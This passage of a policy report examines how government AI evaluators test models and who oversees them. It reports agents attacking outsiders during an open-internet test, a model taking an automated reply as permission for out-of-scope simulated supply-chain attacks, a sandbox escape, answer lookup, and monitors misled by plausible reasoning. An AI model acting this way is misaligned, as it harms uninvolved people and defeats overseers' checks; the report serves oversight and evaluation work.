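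AISI's remedy for poor monitoring was to watch evaluations as they run, but a monitor that relies on the agent's explanation of what it is doing may accept the same false premise as the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents with Mythos 5, the company's offline monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

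### The simulations with GPT-6 Astra

AISI then tested whether other models would do the same, this time with no connection to real systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, using a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

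AISI also rewrote the instructions to limit the task to the listed, local parts of the environment, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. The technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), examined ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most. In these scenarios, Astra frequently reasoned about what was in scope and often attacked anyway, sometimes after classing the attack as allowed.

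In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published results for eight models on 100 such scenarios, with slightly different rates for the two models that had attacked in September.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
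| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's newer models had low rates, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising a test.

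Astra poses the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave better if it thought the targets were real, so the simulations could overstate the danger. AISI's researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had made a similar claim about a real person, and OpenAI found signs of such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where models were doing ordinary work.

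These tests could look for unsanctioned attacks because such attacks had already happened. AISI concluded that a full assessment also means spotting new kinds of failure, which it called "an urgent and open technical question", according to Help Net Security.

### What an absence of bad behaviour could have shown

Seven months before the incident, the UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (18 December 2025) said that no models in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". It also cautioned that AISI's findings were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risks.

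The statement may have been true, since the trends report behind it covered models released up to October 2025 and Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. But a test might not find bad behaviour for several reasons, and only some of them are reassuring.

One assumption is that the model can't carry out the attack. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 simulated runs, which would put its true rate in those scenarios below about 0.6%. But it stopped mainly because the attack looked impractical. The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 7% of runs, and Astra tried in 32%. Even 500 runs without an attempt were very little help in predicting how later models would behave.

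A model may also have had no opportunity to act unasked. The autonomy tests in the UK AI Security Institute's trends report, such as the simplified self-replication tasks, measure whether a model can do something when asked, so they are a poor way to find out what it does unasked, particularly if network controls stop it from reaching anyone outside the test environment.

Another possibility is that the behaviour occurred without anyone noticing. After the July incident, AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar cases that "may have gone unnoticed". As of 25 November 2026, its blog had no post devoted to the results. Anthropic published the results of a similar search, in which its own model, Claude, reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

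A minister would need to know how many runs gave a capable model the chance to misbehave, and how likely AISI was to notice misbehaviour, to interpret "no model has shown this". The press release contains neither figure. AISI's account of the incident doesn't mention the December statement, so outsiders can't tell whether the clean record influenced the decision to leave internet access open.

### Did the system work?

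AISI argues that the incident showed "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That argument has some merit. Its staff contained the incident quickly, notified GitHub and others affected, and published an unflattering account about a week later. They gave Anthropic's researchers access to the transcripts and planned an outside review by METR. Scientific American quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, calling the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he had reservations about the monitoring.

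A maintainer, not AISI's safeguards, stopped the worst attempt by refusing the code. In another case, a member of the public became suspicious of a file and opened it in a secure environment. Neither had agreed to take part in a government test. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its alert came up to three days after the activity began and was triggered by how data was leaving the machine, so an agent that sent data out by a more ordinary route might have continued for longer. AISI deserves credit for disclosing the incident, but the outcome also depended on luck.

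Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter, telling Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." He also distinguishes AISI's case from the others that summer because AISI connected its tests to the internet on purpose. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, and Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests by accident. A technical check could find an accidental connection because it departs from the plan. The same check would have found AISI's internet settings as intended, so someone had to question the plan itself.

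AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was resuming most of its work. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It had also set out to improve how staff make decisions about risk during evaluations, the change most relevant to the judgement it had failed to revisit. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [models] behave as expected", a standard that no longer relies on alignment training.

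AISI's later and harder test, Zero Energy, was a simulated company network that took five months to build and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This time AISI kept internet access off. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. That extra access may partly explain why the prediction failed, and AISI plans to run the next version from outside the network as well. After July, AISI had promised extra checks that its tasks were correctly specified, but those checks either missed this error or did not cover it.

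## Who can scrutinise government evaluators now?

Nobody seems to have re-examined AISI's decision to allow internet access until agents had used it to attack outsiders, though many people were entitled to. Ministers answer for AISI's work, MPs can question its officials and state auditors can read its files. The American and European evaluators have overseers with similar rights. But these rights are only useful to overseers who know what to ask and can judge the answers, parts of which may be secret.

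The table covers four questions about each of the main overseers. In the last column, "not checked" means that the body's publications have not yet been searched for such a review, so it may well have done one. The entry for parliamentary committees is based on reports, report summaries, hearing records, hearing notices, a chair's letter and ministers' written answers, dating from 2023 to 2026.

| Body | May it examine the evaluator? | Can it see secret methods? | Has it the technical skill? | Has it reviewed a threat model? |
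|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: responsible department | Yes, as AISI's parent | Yes | Mostly AISI's own staff | Not checked |
| UK: parliamentary committees | Yes | Only if ministers agree | Small staff, outside advisers | A Lords committee judged priorities; no review of AISI's test assumptions found |
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee | Unclear | Yes, with exceptions | Strong on intelligence, less so on AI | Not checked |
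| UK: National Audit Office | Yes, for value for money | Broad legal access | Strong on audit, can hire specialists | Not checked |
| US: Congress | Yes | Yes, mostly through certain committees | Staff and outside witnesses | Not checked |
| US: Government Accountability Office | Yes | Broad access, weaker for intelligence | In-house scientists | Yes, for nuclear security; AI not checked |
| US: Commerce inspector general | Yes | Yes, for the department's records | Mostly auditors and investigators | Not checked |
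| US: National Academies | Only by arrangement | Only if the government shares them | Yes | Yes, for bioterrorism; AI not checked |
| EU: scientific panel | It advises the AI Office | Where its tasks require it | Yes | Not checked |
| EU: Court of Auditors | Yes, for spending and management | Broad legal access | Strong on audit, can hire specialists | Not checked |
| EU: European Parliament | Yes, by questions and inquiries | Limited | Small research staff | Not checked |

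### Audits of money and audits of assumptions

Several of these bodies exist mainly to check how governments spend money. If one of them audited AISI's study of novices writing virology protocols, it could find out whether the study kept to its budget, whether staff followed the approval rules, and whether ministers got the results in time to use them. The study could pass all three checks even if AISI were wrong to assume that what stops novices is being unable to write a protocol.

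An audit of management comes closer to checking the threat model. An auditor looking at AISI's cyber tests before July 2026 would have asked who approved internet access, when they last reviewed the decision and who could stop a run. The auditor could have asked all this without knowing how Mythos 5 works, and would probably have found that the decision had no review date. Someone who knows what current agents can do would then have had to judge whether the decision was still sound.

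Britain's National Audit Office audits central government on behalf of Parliament. It can examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department uses its resources, and it has a legal right to the documents it needs. The National Audit Act 1983 bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives, such as protecting the public from AI-assisted bioweapons. But the belief that novices get stuck at the protocol is a factual claim on which AISI spends public money, so an ordinary auditor like this should be able to examine it.

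The office already publishes a framework for reviewing the models behind government decisions, including their assumptions. Those models usually forecast things like costs or demand, and auditors can eventually compare the forecasts with the results. A threat model for a biological attack may never get that kind of test. If no attack happens, the assumptions may have been right, the danger may have been small, or a novice may have given up for reasons that nobody recorded. An auditor would therefore have to judge the quality of the evidence, and would need biologists and AI specialists to do it.

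### The United Kingdom

AISI began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists under that name. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that Kanishka Narayan became Minister of State for AI on 20 July 2026, working jointly in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Five days later, the agents in AISI's test began attacking outsiders. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI at the end of November, which he would chair.

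Ministers and their departments can see anything AISI has, but they are poorly placed to audit its threat models. AISI's staff work for the same government and are its main experts on the subject. A minister who wanted a second opinion on whether chatbots help novice virologists would naturally turn to AISI. In a written answer of April 2026, published by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan described AISI's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. Ministers therefore rely on AISI's threat models, and can be badly misled by them if only AISI understands them.

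Two Commons committees have grounds to scrutinise AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examines the spending, administration and policy of the department and its associated public bodies. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has continued to question the AI minister since the reorganisation. Either can call for witnesses and papers and appoint specialist advisers. In practice, neither can make a minister hand over a secret file. Civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers, who decide what officials may disclose.

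MPs have mostly used these powers to ask about developers. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee looked into AISI's access to models. AISI had been unable to test some models before release, and the committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused access. The committee was asking whether AISI could run its tests, which is a separate question from whether they were the right tests.

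The same committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the government made of the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, and how confident it was in developers' safety tests. She did not ask about AISI's own incident, although AISI had published its account a month earlier. Her most pointed questions concerned Matt Clifford, who planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Parliament is good at this kind of scrutiny because an MP can recognise a conflict of interest without technical help. Recognising that a sentence about internet access in a test plan is out of date takes some knowledge of AI agents.

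The House of Lords has come closer to examining a threat model. In February 2024, its Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee thought that the government's view of AI safety had become too narrow and that fears for human existence were exaggerated. It saw more limited near-term risks from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. It considered catastrophic risks less likely but did not rule them out, and it noted the lack of early warning indicators. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reports that the committee also wanted stronger governance in the department to guard against "inadvertent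 regulatory capture and groupthink".

In this case, a committee told officials that they might have the wrong dangers in mind, and that their own way of thinking might be the reason. It did not need secret material to do so. But the committee was ranking dangers, not checking whether a particular test measures one of them. Its ranking also dates from early 2024, more than two years before Mythos 5 came out, so its judgement about which risks are remote needs the same review as AISI's judgement about internet access.

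Hearings can expose assumptions. In a UK Parliament transcript, a Lords committee chair asks the AI minister of the day about an apparent shift in the government's approach, from the opportunities of language models towards safety and risk, after it set up the taskforce that became AISI. In evidence to the House of Commons, a witness described the worry as placing very powerful capabilities "in the hands of arbitrary actors". Evaluators building a threat model have to specify which actors they mean, how many there are and what they can't already do. A specialist with a committee's right to question witnesses could have pursued those points for an hour, but committee members usually get a few minutes each.

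AISI gave evidence to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October 2026. It appeared with senior officials on the last of three panels, after one of former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and one of representatives from four large developers. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee says that the inquiry will stay open and return to unresolved questions instead of closing with a single report. This format suits the problem well because MPs could ask AISI once or twice a year which assumptions it had reviewed since the last hearing and what had changed.

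The Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material that the Commons committees cannot, though ministers can withhold some of it, and its remit may not cover AISI. Its nine members come from both Houses and oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ under the Justice and Security Act 2013. Its oversight of other bodies depends on a memorandum agreed with the Prime Minister. The original memorandum is about ten years older than AISI, and the committee has complained that it leaves out security work that has since moved into ordinary departments. AISI is clearly within the committee's remit only if a later version includes it.

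The Intelligence and Security Committee could still examine AISI indirectly, through the intelligence agencies. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026, in another answer published by Parallel Parliament, that AISI works with the national security community. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helped AISI secure its test environment. Committee members could ask the agencies what they had told AISI about likely attackers, then compare this with the attackers in AISI's tests. That would be a valuable check on one part of a threat model, and MPs on the other committees could not make it. The committee would still need outside help to judge the biology.

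### What the two committee reports of 2026 would change

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came out on 18 November. The members had agreed it on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing with AISI, although they also drew on earlier evidence. It lists ten gaps in the British system:

1. no definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
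3. no independent verification of safety claims
4. weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
5. no required evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

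Nearly all of the ten gaps concern what developers do, or what the government could make them do. The "safety claims" in the third gap are the developers' claims, and none of the gaps concerns the assumptions in AISI's own tests. The Society for Computers & Law gives a fuller account of the recommendations, but it doesn't mention any that would have someone review those assumptions. The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" and worries about losing it, because AISI depends on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract skilled staff.

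Some of the committee's proposals would also suit AISI well. The committee thinks that a material change in a high-risk system's capabilities, safeguards or use should trigger a new assessment. It proposes this rule for developers, but the rule seems equally suited to a government laboratory that runs those systems with the safeguards off. AISI had no such trigger, or none that worked, for its decision on internet access.

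MPs also had to rely largely on trust for their understanding of who might attack. As evidence that people want to misuse AI, the committee cites a public speech in which Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, described rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. That interest is some evidence of motive, but it doesn't show that such people could carry out an attack, or that AI is what they are missing. McCallum may have had much better evidence that he couldn't make public, but a Commons committee can't demand that material.

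The most important proposal for AISI is the new regulator, which would be separate from AISI and have legal powers to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend services. AISI would provide technical evidence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also separates technical work from regulation, arguing that AISI should be an independent technical body at arm's length from government and that becoming a regulator would threaten its trusted status. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar Australian government plan, announced on 10 November, for a new regulator to enforce safety rules while the country's AI Safety Institute provides the expertise.

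A separate regulator would put useful pressure on AISI's threat models. If the regulator blocked a release because of AISI's evidence, the developer would have a strong reason to challenge that evidence and the assumptions behind it, and the money to hire people who could do it well. AISI would need to prepare its reasoning for hostile readers. But developers would challenge AISI for exaggerating the dangers of their products, not for missing them, so whoever designs the regulator would have to give someone else the job of looking for missed dangers.

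The regulator might also lack the expertise to challenge AISI's threat model. If all the government's experts on AI and virology work at AISI, the regulator will either accept that model or compete with AISI for the same few people. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026), a commentary for the law firm Brabners, raises the related concern that a single regulator for every sector could lack the specialist knowledge each sector needs.

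They were writing about the other report, from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses. The committee held ten evidence sessions, received more than 70 written submissions and took advice from Karen Yeung, a professor who works in both law and computer science. It is concerned about discrimination, privacy and whether people harmed by AI systems can get a remedy. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee acknowledges that the government has taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security, but argues that these other harms have been left to a patchwork of laws and regulators.

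The government told AISI in 2025 not to focus on bias, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has now collected a good deal of evidence that bias is doing damage. That evidence can be read as a criticism of the scope of AISI's threat models. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, calls for a single AI regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Such a regulator could cover what AISI leaves out, so AISI need not take up bias again itself.

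The government replied in late November. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, ministers did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal footing for AISI, all of which the committee had recommended, and said that they would keep the present framework under review. An Act of Parliament is the obvious way to require AISI to record its assumptions, review them at fixed intervals and show them to someone outside the institute. Without an Act, AISI can do all of this voluntarily, but ministers can let it stop.

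### The United States

CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, so it falls under the overseers of both. In Congress, the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee oversee NIST and can issue subpoenas. Congress also controls the budget, which may be the power that affects CAISI most, since it has $10 million a year. Members of Congress can read classified material, although their staff need security clearances, and the intelligence committees have the most regular access to intelligence agencies' secrets. As in Britain, the members who know CAISI best are not the ones best placed to examine the classified cyber benchmark that Executive Order 14409 set up. Congress used to get technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, but it stopped funding the office in 1995.

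The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, is probably the best-equipped body in the table. It can evaluate a programme's results as well as its accounts. If an agency withholds records, the GAO can sue for them, though not when the president has designated the activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019, and it has reviewed official assumptions about attackers before, including those behind nuclear power plant security. It doesn't answer to the Commerce Department, so it would meet the definition of an independent auditor.

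The GAO would mainly need a request, since most of its work begins with Congress. It would also need to choose its subject carefully, because a thorough review can easily take a year. Findings about how CAISI decides which attackers to worry about would stay relevant longer than findings about how it tested one model, which several newer models would have replaced by the time the review came out.

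The Commerce Department's inspector general can read the department's records, start an audit without the secretary's permission and take complaints from staff in confidence. If a manager at CAISI ignored an analyst's warning that a test rested on a bad assumption, the inspector general would be a likely person to hear about it. But the office is made up largely of auditors and investigators, so it would have more trouble deciding whether the analyst was right. It also has less protection than the GAO, because the president can remove an inspector general.

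The National Academies, a private non-profit institution that advises the government on science, have the strongest claim to technical skill. Since 1959 their expert panels have assessed NIST's laboratories, including the quality of the research, which an accountant can't judge, and whether the staff and facilities are good enough. CAISI is not one of the laboratories they traditionally assess, so NIST or Congress would have to extend the arrangement. The Academies have also reviewed the government's assessment of the risk of bioterrorism, so there is some precedent for a panel on CAISI's threat models. The main weakness is that NIST commissions the laboratory reviews and agrees what they will cover, and an agency is unlikely to ask about an assumption it doesn't know it is making.

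NIST also invites public comment on its draft guidance, so outsiders can challenge an official view of misuse without needing permission. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a Washington advocacy group, objected that NIST's draft on misuse explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (making things up), although each was likely to matter for misuse. It also warned that a narrow view of misuse would favour technical solutions too heavily. Later evidence gives some support to the objection about hallucination. In the 2025 laboratory trial, models often gave novices wrong sequences and reagents, so an evaluator who ignored hallucination could have overestimated the danger. NIST is free to disagree with commenters, though, and they see only the guidance, not how CAISI applies its own assumptions in a classified test.

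### The European Union

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office. The panel is the only body in the table that exists specifically to provide a government evaluator with outside scientific expertise. Its members advise on which models pose systemic risk, help develop tools and methods for evaluating them, and can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can also appoint members to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

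The panel has the skill, and confidentiality rules let it handle sensitive material. The Act requires members to be independent of AI developers and forbids them to take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel. But the Commission selects them, and part of their job is to help it build its tests. An expert who helped write the AI Office's evaluation for biological weapons could not audit its assumptions, just as AISI's staff could not audit their own. The panel could avoid this problem by keeping some members out of the design work and having them review it instead, which nothing in their duties seems to prevent.

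Qualified alerts partly remedy blind spots, because an expert can use one to raise a danger that the AI Office wasn't looking for. But there is no equivalent alert for overestimated dangers, so an expert who thinks the AI Office worries too much about novices would have to make that case through ordinary advice.

The European Court of Auditors is much more independent, and the EU treaties entitle it to any document it needs for its work. It checks whether the EU has spent money lawfully and managed it well. In 2024 it reported on the EU's investment in AI, a typical subject for it. Like the National Audit Office, it could hire specialists to help it examine an evaluator's effectiveness, in its case the AI Office's, but this would be a new kind of audit for both institutions.

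The European Parliament can question the Commission, refuse to approve its accounts and even dismiss it. It can also set up a committee of inquiry into breaches of EU law or maladministration, but an honest mistake about what stops a novice virologist is neither. Members could still use ordinary hearings to ask how the AI Office chose which attackers to consider in its threat models. The answers would matter more than in Britain or America, because the AI Office can fine a company that refuses to let it test a model. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, also requires the Commission to evaluate how well the AI Office is working and report to the Parliament by August 2028. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so this would not be an independent review, but it would give the Parliament a scheduled opportunity to ask about the threat models.

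### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

An auditor can say that a threat model's estimate is wrong, but not how much risk the public should accept. Developers now largely decide that themselves. The Society for Computers & Law reports that companies told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that the evidence showed they apply different safety thresholds and judge their own systems against them. The EU code also leaves developers to define their risk tiers.

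The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to move the decision on limits to ministers, who answer to Parliament. AISI would tell ministers what the evidence shows, and the regulator would enforce the limits they set. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee also thinks companies, citizens and MPs have a right to know who chose the limits, what evidence supports them and how anyone can challenge them. This is the closest the committee comes to asking for an audit of AISI, because if AISI supplies the evidence, a right to challenge it would also cover AISI's threat model.

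There is a strong case for letting elected politicians decide. Setting any limit means weighing the lives an attack might take against the benefits of a better model, and virologists have no special authority to make that trade-off for everybody else. Other industries offer precedents. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the highest risk that a hazardous industry should impose on any member of the public.

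That example also shows why AI is harder. Specialists at an agency set the figure under powers from Parliament, and they can draw on data from decades of accidents to judge whether a site meets it. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted epidemics, and experts aren't close to agreeing on thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) describes growing official interest in thresholds but says it remains unclear which would be appropriate and how to set them.

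Ministers also have their own interests. The committee's report puts the possible gain to the British economy from AI at up to £400 billion after ten years, and the department that shares the AI minister with the Cabinet Office also promotes business and trade. A minister who publishes a limit takes the blame if it proves too loose or too strict, so it is easiest to publish none. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* quotes US President Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Anyone checking a decision made on that basis would have no stated limit to check it against.

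*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit on risk. A capability threshold is an ability that a model must not have, such as being able to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. A risk threshold is a maximum acceptable level of risk. For example, it might require that the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, and they are also the natural kind for a minister to set, because voters can understand what they permit. But tests measure abilities, so someone has to translate the minister's threshold into a test result, and that translation depends on the threat model.

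Suppose, with invented numbers, that ministers decide a new model may add no more than one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a successful attack by a novice. If AISI assumes that 50 novices will try each year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI, the yearly chance without AI is about one in 2,000. A model could then triple every novice's chances without breaking the limit. If AISI assumes 500 novices instead, the yearly chance without AI is about one in 200, and a model that improves their chances by more than 20% breaks the limit. A model that multiplied a novice's chance of success by about 1.4, the laboratory trial's estimate, would therefore be within the limit if AISI assumed 50 novices but over it if AISI assumed 500.

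Ministers set the same limit in both cases, yet the number of novices determines whether the model goes on sale. This is the weak point in the committee's division between politicians who choose the risk and experts who measure it. Whoever picks the uncertain numbers makes part of the choice, usually without meaning to. The problem remains if the regulator or an international body does the translating. An OECD blog post, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes how AISI and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have already brought nuclear and aviation representatives together with AI developers to discuss such limits. IBTimes UK reports that AISI is expected to publish proposed international technical standards, so its assumptions could soon shape tests in other countries.

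The AISI advice that ministers have made public leaves out most of this. On 30 November 2026, Burnham read MPs passages from a letter that AISI had sent him that weekend. As quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. AISI was frank about its doubts, and the Prime Minister was right to pass them on. But the passages give no probability, no estimate of the harm and no finding that would change AISI's mind. The MPs who heard them chair Parliament's specialist committees and between them have the power to ask for all three.

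With a little more information, a minister could make a real decision. AISI could give the range of plausible values for each uncertain number, say which of them change the verdict, and let ministers choose how cautious to be within that range. In the example, AISI would tell them that the verdict depends on whether 50 or 500 novices would try, and that nobody knows which. A minister who saw only the final recommendation would not know there was a choice to make.

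## What can outsiders check from published methods, and what must stay secret?

A minister can ask AISI for its uncertain numbers, but academics, journalists and rival experts have only what the evaluators publish. Those publications cover results in far more detail than the assumptions behind them.

### What AISI and CAISI publish

AISI is fairly open about its cyber tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four difficulty tiers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert tasks, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI also publishes its testing software, Inspect, which CAISI uses too. Outsiders who use AISI's tools can find faults in them. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that a research firm saw a Chinese model, Kimi K3, escape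 a test environment that AISI had developed.

CAISI publishes some of its methods. NIST's *New Report* announces a guide to the statistics of benchmark testing, and CAISI (2025) describes a tool in which three AI models read records of test runs to look for cheating. CAISI also reported what it found, including three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking puzzle by looking up the answer online.

UK AISI and CAISI have shown that an evaluator can publish a test's assumptions without publishing the test itself. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. The network has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted way in. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Readers can tell from the published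 conditions, without seeing the network's design, that this result is little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended company.

The same assessment doesn't name the American models it used for comparison, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives Kimi K3's score as 32.2% and the average of the "unnamed US models" as 76.2%. Outsiders can still catch some discrepancies. UK AISI and CAISI give another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, a score of 24% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing code that exploits software flaws. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had given it 21.4%. The joint assessment doesn't explain this small difference, but anyone can ask about it because both scores are public.

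Both institutes withhold their private test questions, most of their assumptions about biological and chemical attackers, and anything based on intelligence sources. They also publish little about which results would prompt a warning, so outsiders can't tell whether a threshold is secret or doesn't exist yet. Some public claims also rest on internal work. For example, AISI says the gap between open and closed models is narrower than the six to ten months it estimated in internal evaluations in 2025.

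### Which reasons justify hiding an assumption?

In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute said that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and that it would restrict "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". The word "sensitive" could cover almost anything, but the obvious case is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm. All of these are good reasons to hide something, but only information hazards and national security are good reasons to hide an assumption about attackers, and they often justify hiding only part of it.

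Evaluators have a strong reason to hide test questions, because a developer that had them could train its model to answer them well and look capable, or badly and look safe. The case for hiding assumptions is weaker. Suppose AISI announced that novices get stuck at writing a virology protocol, and a developer then trained its model to refuse to write one. The public would be safer if AISI were right about that step. If it were wrong, the developer would pass the test without reducing the danger, but virologists who read the announcement could point out the mistake. AISI could also wait until after the test to publish, although developers would then know the assumption when they trained their next model.

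Information hazards are a more lasting problem, because a good question about rescuing a failed virus culture stays dangerous after AISI retires the test. But the hazard may be fairly narrow. As examples of hazardous information, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, lists detailed information on how to acquire weapons or accomplish critical parts of an attack, and little-known details about specific pathogens. One of the six categories in its 28 reporting criteria is relevance to a threat, so developers who follow it would explain publicly why a test matters. A government evaluator could do the same. It could say that novices lack hands-on skill, which attackers already know. But a precise list of the steps where attackers fail, marked with the ones that AI can now get them past, would help attackers greatly.

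Developers also have secrets, and they will share less with an evaluator that might publish them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of training data, which helps evaluators infer which dangerous abilities a model may have learned, but puts the company's intellectual property and security at risk if disclosed. That justifies keeping the data private, but not hiding who AISI thinks might build a weapon, because that isn't the developer's information. A threat model does involve the developer's information when it treats the developer's filters as a barrier, but even then AISI could say how much protection it assumes without explaining how the filters work.

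National security is the strongest reason for secrecy. An informant's identity must stay secret, and sometimes the conclusion drawn from their information must too. If the government published its belief that no terrorist group has a trained virologist, a group that did have one would learn that the government didn't know. But many attackers can be described without revealing a source. The EU code, for example, gives the size and budget of a team that might steal a model, and readers can use those figures without knowing which spy agency would agree with them.

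### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

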